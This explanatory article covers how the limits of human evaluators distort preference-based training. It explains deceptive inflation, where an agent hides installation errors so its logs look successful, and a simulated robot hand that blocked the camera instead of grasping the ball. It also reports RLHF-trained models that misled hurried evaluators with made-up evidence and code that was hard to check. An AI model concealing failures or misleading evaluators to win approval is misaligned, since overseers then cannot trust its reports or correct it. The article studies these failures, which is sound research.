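# Limited time, expertise and reasoning capacity of human evaluators in preference-based alignment

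## How human comparisons become a training target

Preference-based alignment methods train AI systems on human judgements of which output is better. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare examples of an AI system's behaviour, a second system learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first system to behave in ways the second predicts people will prefer. Developers turned to RLHF because success at many tasks, such as scrambling an egg or answering a question helpfully, is easy to recognise but hard to define with a formula.

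The result of training can be no better than the human judgements of AI behaviour that go into it. The evaluators who make these judgements may not see everything the system did. They may have half a minute for a document that needs an hour, lack the expertise to spot a mistake, or have all the facts and still fail to work out what follows. The mathematical theory is most developed for cases where evaluators can't see everything, which researchers call partial observability. Whether it also covers the other limits is much less settled, and the answer affects which remedies could help.

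### From comparisons to a trained system

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised the modern procedure, using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, then watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips. For each pair, they marked one clip as better, called the two equal, or said they could not compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out. They took three to five seconds on average to answer.

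Those answers trained a reward model, a neural network that assigns a number to each moment of behaviour. A clip's score is the sum of its numbers, and training adjusts the network until its scores predict which clip people chose. Ordinary reinforcement learning then changes the AI system's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, through trial and error so that it collects more of the predicted reward. Christiano and colleagues ran these steps at the same time, sending the contractors new behaviour to compare as the policy changed, and found that the steady supply of comparisons kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

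Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same steps to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The reward model here takes a prompt and a whole response and returns a single number. In the final step, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward when the policy drifted far from its starting point, because a policy optimized too strongly against an imperfect reward model starts to earn reward for responses the model scores too highly by mistake.

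In 2022, contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Contractor preferences were both the training signal and the main measure of success, so a flaw that contractors could not notice would not have lowered the reward or the reported preference rate, although the team also ran separate benchmarks for truthfulness and toxicity. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked contractors to mark whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would eventually use the text.

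Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward. In a 2024 forum post, *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Leon Lang named ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as products whose developers had used variants of RLHF. In Claude's variant, constitutional AI, an AI model does much of the comparing against a written list of principles. Developers can also write rubrics for an AI grader to apply, and for some tasks a program can check the result, for instance by running tests on code. Lang's list is two years old and does not show how much of the reward in 2026 models comes from people rather than these other sources. Human judgement is still needed when people don't make the comparisons, because somebody has to write the principles or the rubric and decide whether the AI grader's verdicts are acceptable, under much the same limits of time and skill.

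### The choice formula

To learn values from choices, a developer needs a model of how values produce choices. Almost all of RLHF uses the same one. Write G(A) for the return of A, the total value of a complete course of AI behaviour by the evaluator's own standards. The probability that the evaluator picks A over B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (G(A) − G(B))))

The function on the right is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in value into a probability. Statisticians call the formula the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparisons, and AI researchers call a person who chooses this way Boltzmann-rational. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

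The symbol β, called the inverse temperature, sets how strongly an evaluator's choices depend on differences in value. Suppose A is worth 1 more than B. The evaluator picks A about 55% of the time at β = 0.2, 73% at β = 1, and over 99% at β = 5. Increasing the difference in value has the same effect as increasing β, because the formula contains only their product. At β = 1, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. An evaluator who chooses almost at random might therefore be careless about a large difference or careful about a tiny one, and a developer can't tell which from the choices alone.

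Fitting the reward model uses the formula to work back from evaluators' choices to scores. Suppose the model scores the winning clip 1 point higher than the losing clip, which gives the evaluator's choice a predicted probability of 73%. The training loss, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 27% and the loss 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss over all recorded choices.

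### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Under ideal conditions, this procedure provably works. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what a given kind of feedback can reveal about a reward function with infinite data. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Lang's post, restates this result for the case of comparisons, where the choice probabilities determine the return of every possible course of behaviour up to one additive constant.

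The argument is short. Show a Boltzmann-rational evaluator the same pair over and over, and the share of choices for A settles on the true probability p. The sigmoid never gives the same output for two different inputs, so it can be inverted:

G(A) − G(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)) / β

With p at 73.1% and β at 1, the right-hand side comes to 1, the difference from the example above. Now hold B fixed as a reference and repeat this for every other course of behaviour. That gives each return relative to B's. The return of B itself stays unknown, but it does not matter, because adding the same amount to every return never changes which policy has the highest expected return. (If β is also unknown, the whole scale of values is unknown too, which is equally harmless for picking the best policy.)

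Rewards for single steps are harder to infer than totals. A reward function could add a bonus for entering a room and subtract it on leaving without changing the total for any complete trajectory. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of complete trajectories cannot detect such changes or reveal anything about steps that can never occur. Neither gap causes harm while the system stays in the environment where it learned.

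The proof requires an evaluator who sometimes makes mistakes. An evaluator who always picked the better option, however small the difference, would reveal only how the options rank. A ranking is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. A doctor may know that a cure is better than partial relief, and partial relief better than no change, but the choice between certain partial relief and an even chance of a cure or no change depends on how much better each outcome is. A Boltzmann-rational evaluator errs more often when the gap between two options is small, so the error rate measures the gap.

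This makes the result fragile, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and many other kinds of noise carry no such information about size. Christiano and colleagues had already doubted in 2017 that human error falls to zero as the difference in value grows, so they built a 10% chance of a purely random answer into their model. If people do behave that way and a developer leaves out the adjustment, they will choose the better option at most 95% of the time, however large the difference. At β = 1, the formula converts 95% to a difference of about 2.9, so a true difference of 10 would be estimated at less than a third of its size.

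No laboratory has infinite data either. The developer relies on a neural network to generalise from a limited set of choices to pairs that nobody compared, and Lang notes that this is a further assumption, about deep learning rather than about people. His post also lists four assumptions about the evaluators:

- Their preferences come from a reward function. Lang calls this a strong assumption, since people judge by complex learned heuristics and by the instructions an AI company gives them.
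- All evaluators share the same reward function. He finds this one somewhat reasonable, because companies train their evaluators to follow a common specification.
- They are competent to evaluate what the AI system did.
- They observe everything relevant that happened.

Lang and colleagues drop only the last of these assumptions, and they also assume Boltzmann-rational choice. They acknowledge that people are not Boltzmann-rational, but defend the assumption as optimistic because real evaluators should cause problems at least as bad as idealised ones. This seems a fair defence of their warnings, but it gives no reason to rely on the third assumption, competence, which fails whenever an evaluator has too little time, knowledge or reasoning capacity for the task.

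Agreement between evaluators is a weak test of the second and third assumptions. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two people with identical values would agree at about that rate if each independently picked the better response 84% of the time, but so would two people with somewhat different values who made fewer random errors. Two people who fell for the same trick would agree perfectly, even though both were wrong.

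### Error, and the standard it is measured against

Calling a judgement mistaken requires a standard. A convenient one is the evaluator's deliberative judgement, the verdict they would give with all the relevant facts, enough time and enough skill. By this standard, an evaluator errs if they prefer a short answer because they did not notice that it left out a drug interaction, but not if they like short answers and would still prefer them after a day's reflection. Deliberative judgement is an idealisation that nobody can observe directly, and for some questions it may not be unique, but it is clear enough for many practical ones, such as whether a program works or a summary is accurate. The true return is the value this judgement would assign, the judged return is the value the evaluator actually assigns from what they saw and understood, and error is the gap between the two.

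Some of this error is random. When a contractor misclicks or briefly loses focus, the mistake is as likely to favour one response as the other. With enough comparisons, such mistakes cancel out in the ranking, although they can still distort the sizes of the gaps between responses, as the 10% example showed.

Systematic error pushes judgments in the same direction each time, so more data of the same kind doesn't remove it. For example, evaluators might compare two answers to a medical question. One is correct and cautious, with a true return of 2. The other is wrong and confident, with a true return of 1, but its tone leads evaluators to judge it at 3. At β = 1, they choose the wrong answer 73% of the time. Collecting a million more choices would only estimate that percentage more precisely, and inverting the formula would still value the wrong answer at 1 more than the correct one.

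Policy training compounds these measurement errors because it moves the policy toward whatever scores well. If a confident tone earns reward regardless of topic, the trained system will adopt it on every topic, including those where evaluators had never made a mistake. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) explains that the reward model learns from human approval, so a policy can earn reward from any difference between what is good and what people rate as good. The survey also gives reasons to expect systematic errors. Evaluators are often paid by the example, which encourages them to cut corners. Their mistakes can also be correlated, as when people checking text against a set of constraints drift toward evasive, uninformative answers.

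In practice the line between the two kinds of error is less clean than the definitions suggest. Random mistakes cancel only in large numbers, and a reward model fitted to a modest data set keeps some of them as accidental quirks. A policy can exploit a quirk just as it exploits a bias, which is part of the reason for the penalty that Ouyang and colleagues used. The difference is that more comparisons will wear down a quirk and leave a bias where it was. (Telling a bias apart from an unusual value, using choices alone, is a separate and harder problem.)

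### Bounded rationality

Psychologists and economists studied why human error should be systematic long before anyone trained an AI system on human choices. In the classical model, a rational person lists the possible actions, works out the expected value of each and takes the best. Herbert Simon argued in two papers, published in 1955 and 1956, that no real person could do this, and that a sensible way of deciding has to fit both the structure of the environment and the limits of the mind. His best-known proposal was satisficing, which means choosing the first option that is good enough. This work was the origin of bounded rationality, the study of decision making under limits of time, knowledge and computing capacity.

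Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe how research on bounded rationality then split. One tradition followed Simon and looked for simple rules that work well in natural surroundings. Another followed Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who documented systematic departures from logic and probability theory and attributed them to fast, fallible shortcuts. Lieder and Griffiths complain that much work in the second tradition uses "bounded rationality" without saying which limit is at work or how it produces the error, so the term could fit almost any behaviour.

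The proposed remedy, resource-rational analysis, borrows from AI research. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. Resource-rational analysis applies the same test to people. It identifies the way of thinking that makes the best use of a person's limited time and mental capacity, and predicts that people will think roughly that way. The prediction can fail, and other researchers have disputed whether some of the famous biases are errors. But the analysis makes specific predictions about where people will make mistakes, which the single number β cannot do.

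On this account, a contractor with a stack of long answers and a fixed payment for each may well make the best use of their time by glancing at length, layout and tone. Glancing takes seconds, while checking every claim takes minutes, and it often gives the right verdict. The resulting errors would fall mostly on answers that look better than they are. Policy training makes those answers more common because it rewards whatever wins the comparison.

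## Evaluators who cannot see everything that happened

In 2017, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray of OpenAI described training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Evaluators judged it from clips that showed the scene from one side only. The hand learned to move between the ball and the camera instead of grasping the ball. This looked like a grasp from that side, so the evaluators approved it. More time or skill would not have helped them much, because the clips did not show whether the hand held the ball.

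Evaluators of language models face the same problem when they cannot see what the model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* gives the example of ChatGPT users who rated an answer without seeing the web pages it drew on, under a privacy policy that let OpenAI train on their ratings. Scott Emmons, a co-author of the paper, told Filan on episode 33 of the AXRP podcast that he expected these gaps in what evaluators see to grow as AI agents wrote code and took actions that nobody had time to look at.

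### From the record to the judged return

The paper's model separates what happened from what the evaluator saw. A trajectory s is the full sequence of states the world passes through while the AI system acts. An observation function O turns each trajectory into a record O(s), such as a video clip or a log file. The AI system has access to the full state, while the evaluator has only the record. The evaluator knows the record is incomplete and cares about the trajectory behind it, so they have to guess. Their belief B(s | o) is the probability they give to trajectory s after seeing record o. The judged return is the average of the true returns, weighted by that belief:

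judged return of o = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s)

The belief can be any set of probabilities that add up to 1. It may come from careful Bayesian reasoning or from a habit of trusting tidy logs, and the main results hold either way. The evaluator chooses between two records by the usual sigmoid formula, with judged returns in place of true ones. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't average over possible histories like this.

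A simplified version of the paper's main example, which Emmons used in the interview, shows how the model works. An AI agent installs a software package. A successful installation prints nothing, and a failed one prints an error message unless the agent has added an instruction to discard error messages. The numbers here are illustrative. A success has a return of 1, a visible failure 0, and a hidden failure −1, because the user doesn't know the installation is broken. Suppose an evaluator who sees a log with no error message assigns probability 0.8 to a success and 0.2 to a hidden failure. The evaluator then judges the expected return to be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

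The evaluator correctly judges the return of an error message to be 0. Hiding a failure therefore looks better than reporting it by 0.6, when it is actually worse by 1. The evaluator in this example is fairly suspicious and assigns a one-in-five chance to the trick the agent is using. Hiding stops looking better only when the evaluator's trust in a silent log falls to 0.5 or below.

### What standard RLHF then maximises

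A developer who uses standard RLHF treats each choice as a verdict on the trajectory itself. Inverting the sigmoid should then give differences in true return. But the evaluators were comparing records, so it gives differences in judged return. Up to a constant, the developer has inferred

G_obs(s) = judged return of O(s)

and every trajectory that leaves the same record gets the same score. In the installation example at β = 1, evaluators pick a silent log over an error message about 65% of the time. From that percentage the developer concludes that a hidden failure is worth 0.6 more than a visible one.

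Policy training then looks for the policy π with the highest average score, J_obs(π). The correct target is the average true return, J(π). J weights each trajectory's return by how often the trajectory happens under the policy, while J_obs weights it by how strongly the evaluator, on average, believes the trajectory happened. A policy can raise J_obs by doing good things that show up in the record, or by leaving records that make people believe good things happened.

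The derivation needs two assumptions. The trajectory must determine the record without random noise, because otherwise the inversion does not recover an average cleanly. The developer's model must also be able to score whole trajectories, since G_obs may not be a sum of rewards for single states. *When Your AIs Deceive You* extends the argument to direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so dropping the separate reward model does not remove the problem.

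### Overestimation, underestimation and what training does to them

The gap between judged and true return can go either way, and the paper gives each direction its own measure:

overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

For any trajectory, at least one of the two errors, overestimation or underestimation, is zero. In the installation example, the evaluator judges a hidden failure at 0.6 when its return is −1, so they overestimate it by 1.6. They underestimate a success by 0.4.

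Averaging these errors over everything a policy does gives its typical overestimation and underestimation. Suppose the installation succeeds 80% of the time, and compare an agent that reports its failures with one that hides them:

| | Reports failures | Hides failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average true return, J | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Average judged return, J_obs | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Average overestimation | 0 | 0.32 |
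| Average underestimation | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Standard RLHF picks the agent that hides failures, although it is worse by 0.20.

The paper calls this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it, relative to a reference policy (normally the truly optimal one), if evaluators on average both overestimate its return by more and judge its return to be higher. Emmons compared it to how he cleaned the house as a child, by sweeping debris under the couch.

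The other failure is overjustification, in which a policy reduces the evaluator's underestimation at the expense of true return. As a child, Emmons would carry a broom through the living room, though it was out of his way, so that his parents, who were trying to watch television, could see he was working. This made their opinion of his cleaning more accurate, but it made the cleaning worse and disturbed their evening.

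The definition of deceptive inflation borrows from Peter Park and colleagues, who in 2024 described deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Emmons told Filan that his team deliberately left the agent's internal reasoning out of the definition. An agent that finds the error-discarding instruction by trial and error, and keeps using it because its ratings improve, therefore meets the definition even if it has no idea what the evaluator thinks. Some people will object to calling such an agent "deceptive". The definition seems reasonable for studying what training rewards, but a finding of deceptive inflation is not evidence that the agent intended to deceive.

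The choice of reference policy causes more trouble. Filan pointed out that the optimal policy might happen to explain a lot, in which case a policy that merely explains less could count as deceptive. Emmons replied that the team had considered letting readers choose any reference policy, but decided against publishing the definition that way because a poor choice could change its meaning too much.

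Filan also wondered whether overjustification is much of a problem, since a developer worried about misbehaviour might welcome an agent that makes an effort to show its work. Emmons agreed that he wouldn't necessarily call it a new danger, and accepted Filan's description of it as a tax on caution. If evaluators have good reason to suspect hidden failures, an honest agent has to prove that its work is sound, which can take extra effort. The same pressure gives an agent a reason to correct evaluators who underestimate it.

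### Why at least one failure must appear

The paper's central result, Theorem 4.5, links these definitions to standard RLHF. It assumes that each trajectory determines its record. If a policy π_obs maximises J_obs but is not truly optimal, and a policy π\* is truly optimal but does not maximise J_obs, then π_obs must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π\*.

The proof takes only a few lines of subtraction. For every trajectory, overestimation minus underestimation equals judged return minus true return, because one of the two errors is zero and the other is the size of the gap. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

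average overestimation − average underestimation = J_obs(π) − J(π)

Moving from π\* to π_obs raises J_obs, since π_obs maximises it and π\* does not. It also lowers J, since π\* maximises J and π_obs does not. The right-hand side therefore grows, so the left-hand side must too, which means that average overestimation has risen or average underestimation has fallen. A rise in overestimation together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, while a fall in underestimation together with the lower J is overjustification.

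The subtraction applies to any two policies, however they were trained, where one looks better than the other but performs worse. A lemma in the paper's appendix states it in this general form. RLHF matters because it searches for policies that look good. Emmons suspected that any process that maximises people's belief in good results would face the same trade-off. I can't see how such a process could avoid it without another source of information about the results.

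The theorem does not give the size of either error, and it does not imply that every badly chosen policy looks better than it is. Suppose an agent has four options worth 10, −100, 5 and 4. The first two leave identical records, as do the last two, so the evaluator considers both options in a pair equally likely. They therefore value the first pair at −45 and the second at 4.5. Standard RLHF will steer the agent towards the second pair. Even if the agent takes the option worth 5, which the evaluator slightly underrates, it has given up the one worth 10. This counts as overjustification because average underestimation falls from 55 to 0.5 while true return falls from 10 to 5, even though the agent has only avoided an option the evaluator distrusts and has not explained or proved anything.

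### Right and wrong verdicts

If a question has a right answer, and a correct answer has a return of 1, a wrong answer has a return of 0, and the evaluator either accepts or rejects each answer, then overestimation occurs exactly when the evaluator accepts a wrong answer (a false positive), and underestimation occurs when they reject a correct one (a false negative). The false positive rate is average overestimation divided by the share of wrong answers, and the false negative rate is average underestimation divided by the share of correct ones.

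Suppose a system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the evaluator accepts 50 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones. After training, the system still gets 60 right, but the evaluator now accepts 70 answers. The ten extra accepted answers could be wrong ones, correct ones the evaluator used to reject, or a mix. If they are all wrong, the false positive rate doubles from 25% to 50%. If they are all correct, the false negative rate falls from 17% to zero, and the training has helped. The approval rate is 70% in both cases, so a developer needs an independent check of the answers to know which happened. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues ran such a check in 2024, with evaluators who were short of time, and found that RLHF raised the false positive rate.

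### The installation experiments

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on two small simulated tasks. In the first, an agent installs graphics drivers for a reward of 1, and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. Success adds 10, a visible failure subtracts 5, and a hidden failure subtracts 6. In this task, a successful installation appears in the log. But if the log shows nothing after the drivers, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped there or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error.

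In the second task, the agent installs the programming language Python, which is also worth 1, and can then try to install the mathematics package NumPy. Success adds 5 and failure subtracts 1. The default setting prints only errors, so when nothing is printed, the evaluator can't tell whether the installation succeeded or was never attempted. A verbose setting proves success but produces a long log, which subtracts 1 because the evaluator dislikes it.

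The researchers used a synthetic evaluator rather than human participants. They calculated its choice probabilities from the formula, fitted a reward model to them, and computed the best policy for that reward. They then repeated the process with a reward model that took the evaluator's belief into account. Within each setting, all ten training runs gave the same policy.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about silence | Truly best policy | Standard RLHF | RLHF with the belief built in |
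|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Install, log errors | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Stop after drivers | Install, log errors | Stop after drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Install, default log | Stop after Python | Install, default log |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Install, default log | Install, verbose log | Install, default log |

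Standard RLHF failed in all four settings. In the first, deceptive inflation lowers average true return by 0.5. In the second, overjustification lowers it by 3.5, as the agent attempts an installation that fails nine times in ten because a suspicious evaluator would interpret stopping as a cover-up. In the third, the agent does not install NumPy, and a trusting evaluator assumes it is there. In the fourth, the agent takes a penalty for producing a long log that nobody wants to read.

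The researchers also varied the evaluator's belief and the penalties, keeping the chance of success at 50%. In the CUDA task, the agent switched between hiding and logging errors exactly where the theory predicted. With a penalty of 1 for hiding, the switch comes at a suspicion of 5/6, or about 83%. The NumPy results matched the predictions except in four settings, where the agent used verbose logging instead of skipping the installation.

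These runs are a good check on the algebra, but they can't show how often the failures happen with real evaluators and large models. The paper does not document a deployed agent that earned high ratings for actions its evaluators never saw. Emmons told Filan that a basic next step would be to find out how common these failures are in practice and what causes them.

### Better beliefs and their limits

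*When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that an ideal Bayesian evaluator who knows how the environment works and exactly which policy produced the record would not be misled on average. For such an evaluator, J_obs equals J. In the simplified installation example, they would know that silence from the agent that reports failures always means success, and judge it at 1. They would judge silence from the agent that hides failures at 0.6. With an 80% chance of success, the averages are 0.8 and 0.6, which are the true values, so the honest agent scores higher.

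The result follows because a Bayesian's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to their beliefs beforehand. It would hold even if the evaluator saw nothing, because they could work out the policy's expected return directly. The evaluator can still misjudge individual logs. When the second agent hides a failure, the ideal Bayesian overrates that log by 1.6, but also underrates the successes, which offsets the error on average.

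Real evaluators compare records without knowing which policy produced them, so they have to apply one belief to all silent logs. Even an accurate belief about the trained agent may not stop RLHF from rewarding concealment. The evaluator in the simplified example thinks 80% of silent logs are successes, which is correct for the agent that hides its failures, but standard RLHF still favors that agent over the honest one.

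Evaluators could try to choose their beliefs strategically, and Emmons said his team had thought about this. Too much suspicion produces agents that constantly prove their innocence, while too little produces agents that hide things. A level in between may give good behaviour, but such a level doesn't always exist. In the CUDA task, when the chance of success is below one in three, the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers. No level of suspicion leads standard RLHF to that policy as long as success is possible, because stopping always leaves the ambiguous log, whereas an attempt with errors hidden leaves either the same log or a visible success. Another example in the paper's appendix shows more generally that no pattern of choices between records can teach standard RLHF to prefer the best action when that action sometimes leaves a worse-looking record than an inferior action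 and otherwise leaves the same one.

### What a developer can recover by knowing the belief

The problem is partly misspecification, because the developer's formula assumes that the evaluator saw everything. Emmons gave an extreme example of how a better formula could help. If a faulty screen swaps red and blue, evaluators who like red will choose blue, and a developer who knows about the fault can reverse their answers.

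In the general case, a matrix B represents the evaluator's beliefs, with a row for each record and a column for each trajectory. Multiplying B by the list of true returns gives the list of judged returns, which the evaluator's choices reveal up to a constant. A developer who knows B can then work out which true returns would produce those judgements. The kernel of B is the set of changes to the true returns that leave every judged return the same, so comparisons cannot detect them.

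Not every change in the kernel is possible, though. If values come from rewards for individual states, a trajectory's return has to be the sum of the rewards along it. Write Γ for the map that does this adding up. Its image is the set of all returns that some assignment of rewards could produce. Theorem 5.2 of *When Your AIs Deceive You* states that the choices determine the true return up to a constant and an element of

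ambiguity = ker B ∩ im Γ

that is, the changes that are both invisible in the comparisons and consistent with some reward function. If zero is the only such change, the developer can recover the return exactly, given unlimited comparisons and a correct model of how the evaluator chooses.

In the NumPy task, the ambiguity disappears. An empty log shows that the agent did nothing, which is worth 0. A log with only a visible failure is worth −1, so a failure lowers the value by 1. Python followed by a visible NumPy failure is worth 0, so Python alone must be worth 1. Only a log that shows nothing after Python is still unclear. If the evaluator believes with probability 0.9 that such a log means NumPy was installed successfully, they judge it to be worth 5.5. The developer knows that this judgement gives a weight of 0.1 to Python alone, and can therefore calculate that Python followed by a successful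 NumPy installation is worth 6 in total, which is correct.

The same steps fail for CUDA because an empty log might hide a failure, so the calculation has no certain starting point. A successful installation also leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. If an evaluator who sees a success thinks the two cases equally likely, adding 100 to the return of a success with error messages switched off and subtracting 100 from that of an ordinary success would change none of their choices. A developer who inferred those returns would train an agent to switch off error messages, even with a perfect model of the evaluator's belief. This ambiguity explains why the belief-aware method still failed in the first setting of the experiments. The second setting had the same ambiguity, and the researchers attributed the correct result there to luck.

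An evaluator's judgments can be easier to correct when their view is noisy than when it is clear but incomplete. Suppose two outcomes are worth −1 and 2, and a display that shows which one occurred is right two times in three. An evaluator who starts out thinking the outcomes equally likely values the two readings at 0 and 1. The developer knows that switching from one reading to the other moves a third of the evaluator's belief from the worse outcome to the better one, so a difference of 1 in judged return means a true difference of 3. If the display showed the same reading for both outcomes, the developer could not recover that difference. Emmons summed up the requirement as feedback on a diverse enough range of mixtures.

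When some ambiguity remains, knowing the evaluator's belief can make things worse. Suppose two actions that look alike are each worth 1 and a third, clearly visible action is worth 2. Standard RLHF correctly favors the third. But if the evaluator thinks the two lookalikes are equally probable, returns of 11 and −9 for them would fit the evaluator's choices just as well, because they also average 1. A developer who used those values would train the agent to take the wrong action. The developer needs a further rule for choosing among the returns that fit, which the paper leaves to future work.

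The belief matrix is also hard to obtain. It can differ from person to person. In a complex environment, nobody has beliefs about every detail of the state, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling beliefs about only the features that matter. They prove that small mistakes in the matrix cause only small mistakes in the inferred return, provided the ambiguity vanishes. Filan noted that the theorem measures mistakes in the matrix with a matrix norm, so it is unclear which misunderstandings of human beliefs would count as small. Emmons proposed an experiment that would avoid writing the matrix down. A language model can probably predict what a person would conclude from a silent log, so a developer could add that prediction to the reward model's training data.

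## Evaluators with too little time or too little expertise

Even a complete record is little use to an evaluator who lacks the time to read it or the expertise to understand it. In his forum post, Lang lists limited time, limited expertise and missing observations among the reasons an AI system might mislead its evaluators. He and his co-authors studied missing observations, partly because they are easy to model, and left the connection with time and expertise to future work.

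### What would fix the mistake

One way to tell these limits apart is to ask what would fix the mistake. An evaluator lacks time if they would judge the same material correctly given longer, and lacks expertise if they would need training in the field instead. An evaluator with time to read only 200 lines of a log will miss an error message on line 4,000. More time would fix that, but it would not help if the agent had kept the message out of the log.

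Let a(t, k) be the chance that an evaluator with training k reaches the correct verdict in t minutes, and suppose it is currently low. Time is the limit if a(T, k) is high for some longer but still practical T. Expertise is the limit if a(T, k) stays low for every practical T, but a(T, k′) is high for someone with better training k′.

The word "practical" reflects an assumption that evaluators spend any extra time on the material, not on learning the field. Without this limit, every lack of expertise would count as a lack of time, because many people could train themselves in a new field with four years and a good library. Web access falls in between, because an evaluator who looks up a term learns a little of the field.

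Expertise also saves time. An experienced programmer may see within a minute that a loop stops one step too early, while a beginner needs an hour of working through the program by hand to find the same mistake. A beginner who gets ten minutes will miss it. By the definitions above, the limit is time, because another fifty minutes would be enough, even though a more skilled evaluator would also have caught the mistake in ten. If a skilled evaluator with plenty of time still gets a judgment wrong, the cause must be something else, such as missing facts or a question that has no agreed answer.

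### Three minutes for a long passage

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on hurried evaluators, which covered two tasks and took 150 hours of human work.

The reading task used questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words), which would take about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary pace. Each question had two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. A model chose an answer and argued for it, and an evaluator who could consult the passage had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers with experience of this kind of work, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

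In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program solved a given problem. They could write their own tests and run the program. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

Wen and colleagues took one small language model for each task and compared its outputs before and after RLHF on 250 questions. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew which version of the model had produced the output. The researchers ran RLHF on the reading model twice, each time with a different reward model. One was trained on human verdicts on this kind of question and argument, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. For programming, there weren't enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so the researchers simulated one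 by rewarding the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests. They used two tests because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' accuracy, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 57.1% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 59.2% → 51.8% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
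| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 68.7% → 54.3% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate here is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. RLHF hardly changed how often the models were right, but it made evaluators much worse at judging whether an answer was right. In one of the reading runs, they did worse than chance. Depending on the run, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF.

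Evaluators tried at least as hard after RLHF as before. They used their full three minutes on the reading task both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540). But the outputs had become harder to check. When the original reading model's arguments defended a wrong answer, they sometimes began by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other. The trained model's arguments were consistent and included more convincing made-up evidence. The trained programming model wrote fewer helper functions and more tangled code. One of its programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full tests, against 58.3% for the original model's attempt at the same problem.

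Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness instead of one that imitated human approval. These models got better at the tasks, and their mistakes fooled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the models to mislead evaluators.

The experiment does not directly show that time was the limiting factor, because the researchers never gave the same evaluators longer. Time is the most likely explanation for the reading task, where the evaluators were practised readers who ran out of time, and the reference answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. The explanation is less clear for programming, where evaluators used a little over nine of their ten minutes on average. At least some stopped early, and a better programmer might have written tougher tests in the same time.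 Wen and colleagues list the effect of evaluators' skill among the questions they did not study.

### A dispute over the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found two problems with the reading experiment that the original paper had not mentioned. The reward models never received the passage, so they could not check an answer or a quotation against it. The model being trained received only the opening of the passage, roughly a tenth of the average passage length. When Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, it classified 86% to 88% of the examples as lacking enough information to settle the question.

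If a model can't find the answer and is rewarded by a judge that can't check it, the model can learn little except how to argue. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then repaired the set-up for the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%, where the original had stayed near 50%. (The appendix to the critique gives the rise as 36% to 70%.)

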